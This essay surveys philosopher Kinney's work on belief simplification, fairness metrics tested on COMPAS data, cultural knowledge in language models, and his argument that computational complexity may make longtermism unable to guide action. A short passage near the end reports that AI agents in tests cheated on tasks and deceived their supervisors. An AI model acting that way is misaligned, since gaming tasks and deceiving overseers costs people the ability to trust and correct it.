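Outright beliefs are supposed to simplify reasoning by letting someone with a credence of 0.97 that Jones smokes ignore the other 3%. Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* raises a difficulty about changes of context. A credence of 0.97 might be enough for small talk but not for a large insurance policy, and each time we start treating something as settled, our other credences have to change to fit. If we make these changes by a process resembling conditionalization, which Staffel calls "pseudo-conditionalization",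 raising the credence from 0.97 to 1 takes about as much work as learning that Jones smokes.

Kinney's reply appeared in the journal *Mind* on October 1, 2025, nearly two years after Kinney first presented it at a conference. It relies on beliefs about what influences what. For example, someone might believe that, of 20 yes-or-no facts, only smoking and asbestos directly affect Jones's risk of lung cancer. Once they know about those two, they can ignore the rest and consider four combinations instead of more than a million.

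One reason to hold outright beliefs about what influences what, instead of very high credences, is that credences would require us to keep every rival pattern of influence in mind. Even four variables can be joined by arrows in 543 ways without forming a loop. But with Kinney's shortcut, a mistaken belief can lead us to ignore relevant evidence. If radon also causes lung cancer and I believe it has no influence, learning that Jones's house is full of it will not change my credence that Jones has lung cancer. The shortcut also saves little effort for someone who believes that almost everything influences everything else.

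Kinney's work with Wolpert applies a similar idea to mathematics in two papers listed on his curriculum vitae, the prize-winning essay *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2021) and *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science* (2024). Wolpert and Kinney treat mathematical reasoning as a noisy process, in which there is only some probability that mathematicians will accept a given formula as a theorem. On the usual view, a formula either follows from the axioms or it doesn't. Treating reasoning as noisy helps explain why a second proof of a known theorem is worth having. If two independent proofs each have a 5% chance of containing a fatal mistake, the chance that both do is 0.25%. A defender of the usual view could accept all this and attribute the noise to mathematicians rather than to mathematics itself.

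### Fairness and accuracy in prediction algorithms

In 2025 Kinney published two papers on AI systems, both about harms in everyday use rather than whether AI could cause a catastrophe. One is about algorithms that treat some groups worse than others, and the other is about language models that have little information about many cultures or repeat stereotypes about them.

In *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, Kinney (2025) returns to the problem of combining different judgments, this time from different measures of the same algorithm's fairness and accuracy. A podcast service might make more accurate recommendations by suggesting true crime to every new female user, but many people would consider that unfair. There are infinitely many reasonable measures of accuracy, and one survey lists 18 measures of fairness.

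Kinney argues that the overall value of an algorithm should be a weighted sum:

Overall value = α + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Each u is the utility a person assigns to the algorithm's score on one measure, each w is the weight of that measure, and α is a constant. The argument adapts a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Kinney holds that if two algorithms have the same expected utility on every measure, we should be indifferent between them overall. It follows mathematically that the overall value is a weighted sum. The theorem does not determine the weights or the utilities, which Kinney leaves to moral and political debate.

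The condition is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose one algorithm has a 50% chance of being both fair and accurate and a 50% chance of being neither. Another has a 50% chance of being fair but inaccurate and a 50% chance of being accurate but unfair. Each measure has the same expected utility in both cases, so the condition implies that we should be indifferent, but it seems reasonable to prefer the second algorithm because it can't fail on both measures. Kinney allows for this preference by adding a utility that depends on several measures at once. This saves the theorem, but with enough additions of this kind, a weighted sum can represent almost any preference.

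Kinney also considers an objection based on work by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. Two options may look equally good in advance to everyone involved, even though only one risks leaving someone very badly off. Kinney accepts that this matters when we add up real people's well-being, but says a measure of fairness is not a person who can be wronged. That is true, but real people may be harmed when an algorithm scores badly on fairness.

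To illustrate the method, Kinney used 7,212 records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used an algorithm called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. COMPAS gives scores up to ten, which Kinney converted into probabilities, so that a score of 3 became 30%. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the average predicted chance of reoffending was nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for others. The difference gives a score of −0.145 for "equal opportunity", where zero is perfect. The Brier score measures accuracy using the squared gap between prediction and outcome, and the logarithmic score measures it using the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

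| Measure | Score | Utility, first version | Utility, second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier accuracy | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic accuracy | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |

In the first version, each utility is one divided by the size of the score. COMPAS then gets its highest rating from someone who cares only about equal opportunity, which is odd because the algorithm is best known for being unfair. Kinney suggests that COMPAS may be even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or that we should penalize unfairness more. The second version does so by taking the logarithm of the utility for equal opportunity, and COMPAS then gets its highest rating from someone who cares only about the Brier score.

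Changing the formula reversed the result, so these figures don't show whether COMPAS is more unfair than inaccurate. Kinney says the method is mainly for comparing algorithms. An algorithm that gave every defendant a 50% chance of reoffending would score −0.5 on the Brier measure, slightly worse than COMPAS, but −0.693 on the logarithmic measure, better than COMPAS. It would also have perfect equal opportunity. Part of the problem may be the conversion of COMPAS scores to probabilities, since a score of 3 out of 10 need not mean a 30% chance of reoffending.

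### What language models know about different cultures

Kinney was joint first author of the other paper, which he wrote with researchers at Google. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models show more cultural knowledge if they can look things up. They ran three small models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B) with and without text from a purpose-built database of cultural facts. They also tested Gemini with Google search.

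The first test had about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries. On a question about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini chose Real Madrid on its own, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club. Gemini answered 60.3% of the questions about Ethiopia correctly on its own, 62.9% with the best version of the database and 74.2% with search. It also did best with search on a test of social norms. The database had mixed effects on the other two models, partly because it lacked many of the relevant facts.

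Search made Gemini's answers worse in a third test, which measured stereotyping. A typical question described someone as "a fighter" and asked the model to choose the person's nationality from four options or say that it was unsure. Only "unsure" counted as correct. Gemini chose the stereotyped answer considerably more often with search than without it, perhaps because web pages present stereotypes as facts.

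The researchers then had Gemini write stories set in each of the ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Neither search nor the database made a significant difference (p = 0.827). Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture is different from writing like someone who has lived in it. Gemini with search sometimes summarized the topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked it down, so the ratings are not a pure test of this conclusion. All the tests were in English. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems.

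## The argument that longtermism cannot guide action

Kinney posted *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* on the Effective Altruism Forum on August 31, 2022, a year into his job at Princeton and a day before the close of a contest for criticism of the effective altruism movement. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) explained in *Announcing a contest* that authors could enter a Forum post just by tagging it with the contest's topic. The Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page lists Kinney's essay under that topic, with 41 points and 46 comments. Kinney's essay was not among the 31 that won prizes, out of 341 submissions.

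Kinney accepts that we should care about people who will live in the distant future. In the essay, Kinney argues against the assumption that we are capable of the reasoning this requires. Kinney thought longtermists had underestimated how difficult that reasoning is. The title of Kinney's Oxford talk that November, "Computational Complexity and Consequentialism", suggests a broader criticism, since consequentialists judge acts by all their effects, near and far. Kinney's curriculum vitae, which runs to autumn 2025, lists no later work on longtermism.

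A more familiar objection is that we can hardly predict the far future at all, so near-term effects might still largely determine which act has the best expected results. Tarsney (2022) examines this possibility in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Kinney's objection would apply even if we had a correct theory of how all events influence one another, because we might be unable to work out what the theory implies.

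### The three premises

Kinney argues from three premises:

- *Prevent Possible Harms*: if an event might occur, there is some loss so great that, if the event would cause it, we ought to take costly steps now to make the event less likely or limit the damage.
- *Don't Prevent Impossible Harms*: if an event will not occur, no loss is great enough to justify such steps.
- *No Efficient Algorithm*: there might be no efficient method that can take any theory of how events are related, and any very harmful event, and correctly determine whether the event could occur according to the theory.

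Kinney attributes Prevent Possible Harms to Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism. Kinney's example of an impossible harm is Venus leaving its orbit tomorrow and hitting Earth. This would be a catastrophe, but it won't happen, so we should spend nothing on preventing it.

It follows that there might be no efficient way to work out, in every case, whether we ought to act. Kinney also assumes that a general guide to action must let us work out efficiently what it recommends in any given case, and so concludes that longtermism may not be action-guiding.

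One reader doubted that most longtermists would accept Prevent Possible Harms. A nearby star might explode, for example, and there may be nothing we can do about it. Longtermists usually compare a project's cost with how much it would reduce a risk, so they would not spend money on this risk just because the explosion would be terrible.

The phrase "will not occur" in Don't Prevent Impossible Harms is also a problem. Most people who insure their houses against fire will never have a fire, but buying insurance is still reasonable because they can't know this in advance. In a more mathematical version of the argument, Kinney replaces the phrase with "has probability zero".

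### Why it can be hard to tell whether an event is possible

In the mathematical version, a theory is a belief network, a Bayesian network each of whose variables is either true or false. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given variable in such a network has a positive probability of being true.

Three fair coins are enough to show the kind of problem involved. Let x1 mean that the first coin lands heads, x2 that the second does and x3 that the third does. Suppose a disaster happens if and only if this is true:

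(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3)

Four of the eight possible results satisfy both conditions, so the disaster has a probability of 4/8. If the disaster also required "not x2" and "not x3", the first coin would have to land both heads and tails, so the probability would be 0.

We can draw this as a network with arrows from the coins to the conditions and from the conditions to the disaster. Someone could draw every arrow correctly without realizing that the disaster was impossible. With three coins they could check every case, but 50 coins have about 10^15 possible cases. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would need 13 days for 50 coins and more than 36 years for 60.

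We have a fast method when each condition mentions at most two coins, as in this example, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case when conditions mention three. If somebody tells us which results would cause the disaster, though, we can quickly check whether they are right.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". P is the class of yes-or-no problems we can quickly solve. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Whether P equals NP is one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. A fast method for the three-coin conditions would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. So would a fast method for Cooper's problem, because we can turn any set of coin conditions into a network.

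Most experts believe that P does not equal NP. If they are right, no method can quickly determine what is possible in every belief network. Nobody has proved that P does not equal NP, so Kinney concludes only that longtermism "may" not be action-guiding. The result is also about the worst cases, and computers often solve problems of this kind with thousands of variables because practical problems tend to have helpful structure.

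Kinney thinks it unlikely that disasters are always easy cases, because we can't tell which events are bad just from how they are connected. Someone who saw a spreadsheet of numbered propositions and their probabilities, without knowing what the propositions were, could not pick out the catastrophes. One reader replied that intelligent beings try to avoid bad outcomes, which might show up in the probabilities. Even so, there seems to be no reason why every catastrophe should be in a simple part of the network.

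### Forecasters use simple models

Several readers objected that real forecasters never face the hard problem, because nobody could get a probability out of a model that was too complicated to compute. One reader gave the example of forecasting whether Alexander Lukashenko will remain president of Belarus. Forecasters can't learn every relevant fact, but they can start with how long similar dictators have lasted and adjust for current circumstances. Another reader concluded that the important question is whether simple models make good predictions, and that the results about complexity don't help answer it.

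Kinney agreed that we could easily design a simple network with an AI apocalypse in it, but asked why we should trust it enough to make a costly bet. Intelligent creatures and their interactions are extremely complex, so Kinney thinks they need careful modeling before we can make meaningful predictions. Kinney also suggested that people who give an event a positive probability may be contradicting their other beliefs without knowing it.

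This is a fair challenge to forecasters, but it is mostly about evidence. Even if computers could solve NP-hard problems instantly, we would still need a reason to trust a simple model of AI. Kinney's own work also gives forecasters some ways to simplify. The later paper in *Mind* shows how beliefs about what influences what can make reasoning tractable, and Kinney's account of explanation lets us leave out detail that could not change our choices. As with any model, these methods can go wrong if we leave out something important.

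Readers also pointed to forecasters with good track records, including some futurists. Kinney replied that predicting an event is different from giving it a probability, and that it was unclear how to turn the futurists' predictions into decisions.

### Approximate answers

We rarely need an exact probability to decide what to do, and a computer can estimate one by simulating the coin tosses many times and counting how often the disaster happens. Kinney accepts that this is efficient in a simple case, but points out that halving the margin of error takes four times as long. If we can estimate a probability to within 0.05 in one minute, getting within 0.025 takes four minutes, and getting within 0.0001 takes 250,000 minutes, or about 174 days.

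The arithmetic is right, but the problem is less serious than it sounds. A thousand computers could share the work and finish in about four hours. Distinguishing a small probability from zero also takes far fewer simulations than measuring it precisely. A disaster with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance will almost certainly happen at least once in 92,000 simulations. At 2,000 simulations a minute, roughly the speed implied by Kinney's example, this takes 46 minutes. Simulation can't rule out even smaller probabilities, but many decisions would not depend on them.

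Kinney's other reply is stronger. We also want to update our credences when we learn something, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximate updating is intractable in general. To see why, suppose that a disaster depends on how 50 coins land, in a way so complicated that we can't tell whether the disaster is possible. An alarm sounds if the disaster happens or if 60 other coins all land heads.

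Suppose the alarm sounds. If the disaster is impossible, our credence in it should be 0. If it is possible, it had a probability of at least 1 in 2^50, about a thousand times the probability of 60 heads, so our credence should be above 0.99. We could therefore use even a rough estimate to tell whether the disaster is possible, which would solve the hard problem. Simulation doesn't help, because the alarm almost never sounds.

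In 1997 Dagum and Luby found an efficient method for networks without extreme probabilities. Kinney objects that using it requires assuming that no combination of events is impossible. The principle Don't Prevent Impossible Harms would then never apply.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another possible solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. If prevention always costs at least $1 million and no disaster is worse than losing $1 billion, we can ignore any disaster with a probability below 1 in 1,000. Kinney replies that deciding whether a probability is above a threshold is also NP-hard.

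Kinney's proof of this fails as written. It relies on using a fast method to learn that, for a threshold below one half, either the event or its absence has a probability above the threshold. This is true of every event, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so learning it gives us no information about the network and can't help us solve a hard problem.

The claim itself is correct, and there is a simple way to prove it. Let D be the disaster and let A be an independent event with probability e, where e is the threshold. Then:

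P(D or A) = e + (1 − e) × P(D)

This probability is greater than the threshold e only if D is possible. If e is 0.001, the probability is 0.5005 for the original three-coin disaster and exactly 0.001 for the impossible version. We could therefore use any fast test of whether a probability exceeds the threshold to find out whether a disaster is possible.

However, this proof depends on tiny differences in probability. With 50 coins, the probability of "D or A" might exceed the threshold by less than 10^-15. A longtermist could reasonably treat that as a tie, so this is a weaker objection to using thresholds in practice than the objection about updating on evidence.

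### Giving every event some probability

One reader asked why we can't give every possible event a positive probability and then concentrate on the more likely ones. The reader argued that AI either will or won't have caused human extinction by 2100, and that it would be absurd to give either outcome a probability of zero.

Kinney replied that dividing the future into two possibilities doesn't mean that both have a positive probability. If we toss a fair coin forever, it will land heads either finitely or infinitely many times, but the probability of finitely many heads is zero. We can give both candidates in an election a positive probability because we know how votes decide the winner. Kinney didn't think we had anything like this understanding of artificial general intelligence.

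The coin example shows that some descriptions of the future have probability zero, but we know this because we understand fair coins well. Uncertainty about AI is different. Suppose I am 90% confident that the wiring in my house can't start a fire, and that if it can, I put the risk at 1 in 100. My credence in a fire should then be 0.001, and I can use that figure to decide how much to spend on an electrician without first settling whether a fire is possible.

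Kinney worries that such a credence might contradict the rest of a person's beliefs. If my theory of wiring implies that a fire is impossible, then 0.001 is the wrong credence, even if I could never work that out. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction allows credences like this, as long as nobody can exploit them with a strategy that is quick to compute. Kinney admires the theory but is "nervous" about letting such credences guide what we do.

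Kinney sees a danger that we would spend more and more on less and less likely catastrophes. Philosophers call this fanaticism. A well-known example is Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. One reader suggested that fanaticism was Kinney's real objection and that complexity had little to do with it. Kinney answered that complexity makes the problem worse, because we can't check whether these small probabilities are consistent with our other beliefs.

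Kinney's own attitude to fanaticism is unusual. In the essay, Kinney says that if Prevent Possible Harms could guide us, we ought to be fanatics. In the comments, Kinney explains that fanaticism is acceptable if some events have probability zero, since we could then ignore them. For the many longtermists who reject fanaticism anyway, Kinney suggests that the best option is to give everything a positive probability, limit how bad events and how burdensome precautions can be, and hope that simulations are precise enough. This concedes a good deal, because it gives longtermists a way to make decisions without first working out which harms are possible.

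### Does the argument also count against near-term aid?

Another reader thought the argument "seems to prove too much". Saving a drowning child also has effects that last for centuries, through what the child and their descendants do, and a consequentialist can't compute all of these either. The argument may be even more damaging to theories that forbid any act with a nonzero chance of killing someone, because following them requires knowing which chances are exactly zero.

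Kinney replied that we should be skeptical of claims that an event has a positive probability when it has never happened and nobody has a well-developed model of how it would. These problems are more common in long-term predictions. Since working out what is possible is intractable in general, Kinney thinks we should ask for a demonstrably tractable model before we make massive sacrifices.

This is a good reason to trust a forecast about malaria nets more than one about human extinction. It is enough for people who mainly want to help those in need now. But a strict consequentialist also has to count the distant effects of the nets, which are as hard to compute as those of any longtermist project.

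### Kinney's recommendations

Kinney wants effective altruists to focus on people in danger now. In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we should ruin our clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pool, rich people should give up much more than they do to help the global poor. Kinney thinks Singer was mostly right. We can see that the child is drowning and be confident that jumping in will help. Kinney also supports work on climate change and nuclear war because both endanger people alive today.

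For long-term risks, Kinney recommends spending less on forecasting and more on modeling. He says researchers who suspect that a system could cause a catastrophe should build a tractable model of it, compare the model with data and improve it until its estimates are reliable. One reader preferred detailed models where possible but warned that people often trust them too much, for example by overlooking risks that climate models leave out. Another reader asked about making society more resilient, and Kinney agreed that we could do much more of this without predicting specific disasters.

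Kinney also suggests that longtermists fund research on whether P equals NP, since they would benefit if it did.

### AI catastrophe, in 2022 and now

In 2022 Kinney doubted that anyone had a data-supported model showing that AI could cause a catastrophe, and wrote that we did not know whether a superintelligence capable of threatening humanity was physically possible. Ord had cited a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance that it would by 2025. Kinney saw little value in these estimates because they didn't come from a tested model.

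A reader suggested that superintelligence must be possible because we could scan the brain of a genius such as John von Neumann and run the copy faster. Kinney replied that we can also imagine an object accelerating past the speed of light, though that is physically impossible. Despite these doubts, he approved of effective altruists funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, because better algorithms might bring risks we can't yet forecast.

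By late 2026, researchers and AI companies had documented many cases of AI agents misbehaving. In tests, some agents had cheated on their tasks or deceived the people supervising them.

These cases show that some of the behavior that worries longtermists is possible. They don't amount to a model of how AI could cause human extinction, but researchers can use them as data to build one. They also make AI more like the risks Kinney already took seriously, since agents that cheat or deceive could harm people alive today.

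By late 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals NP. A proof that they differ would establish that no efficient method works for every belief network, but forecasters could still use simple models. A proof that they are equal might not help longtermists in practice, because a method that took n^100 steps for n coins would count as efficient but would need 10^100 steps for ten coins.
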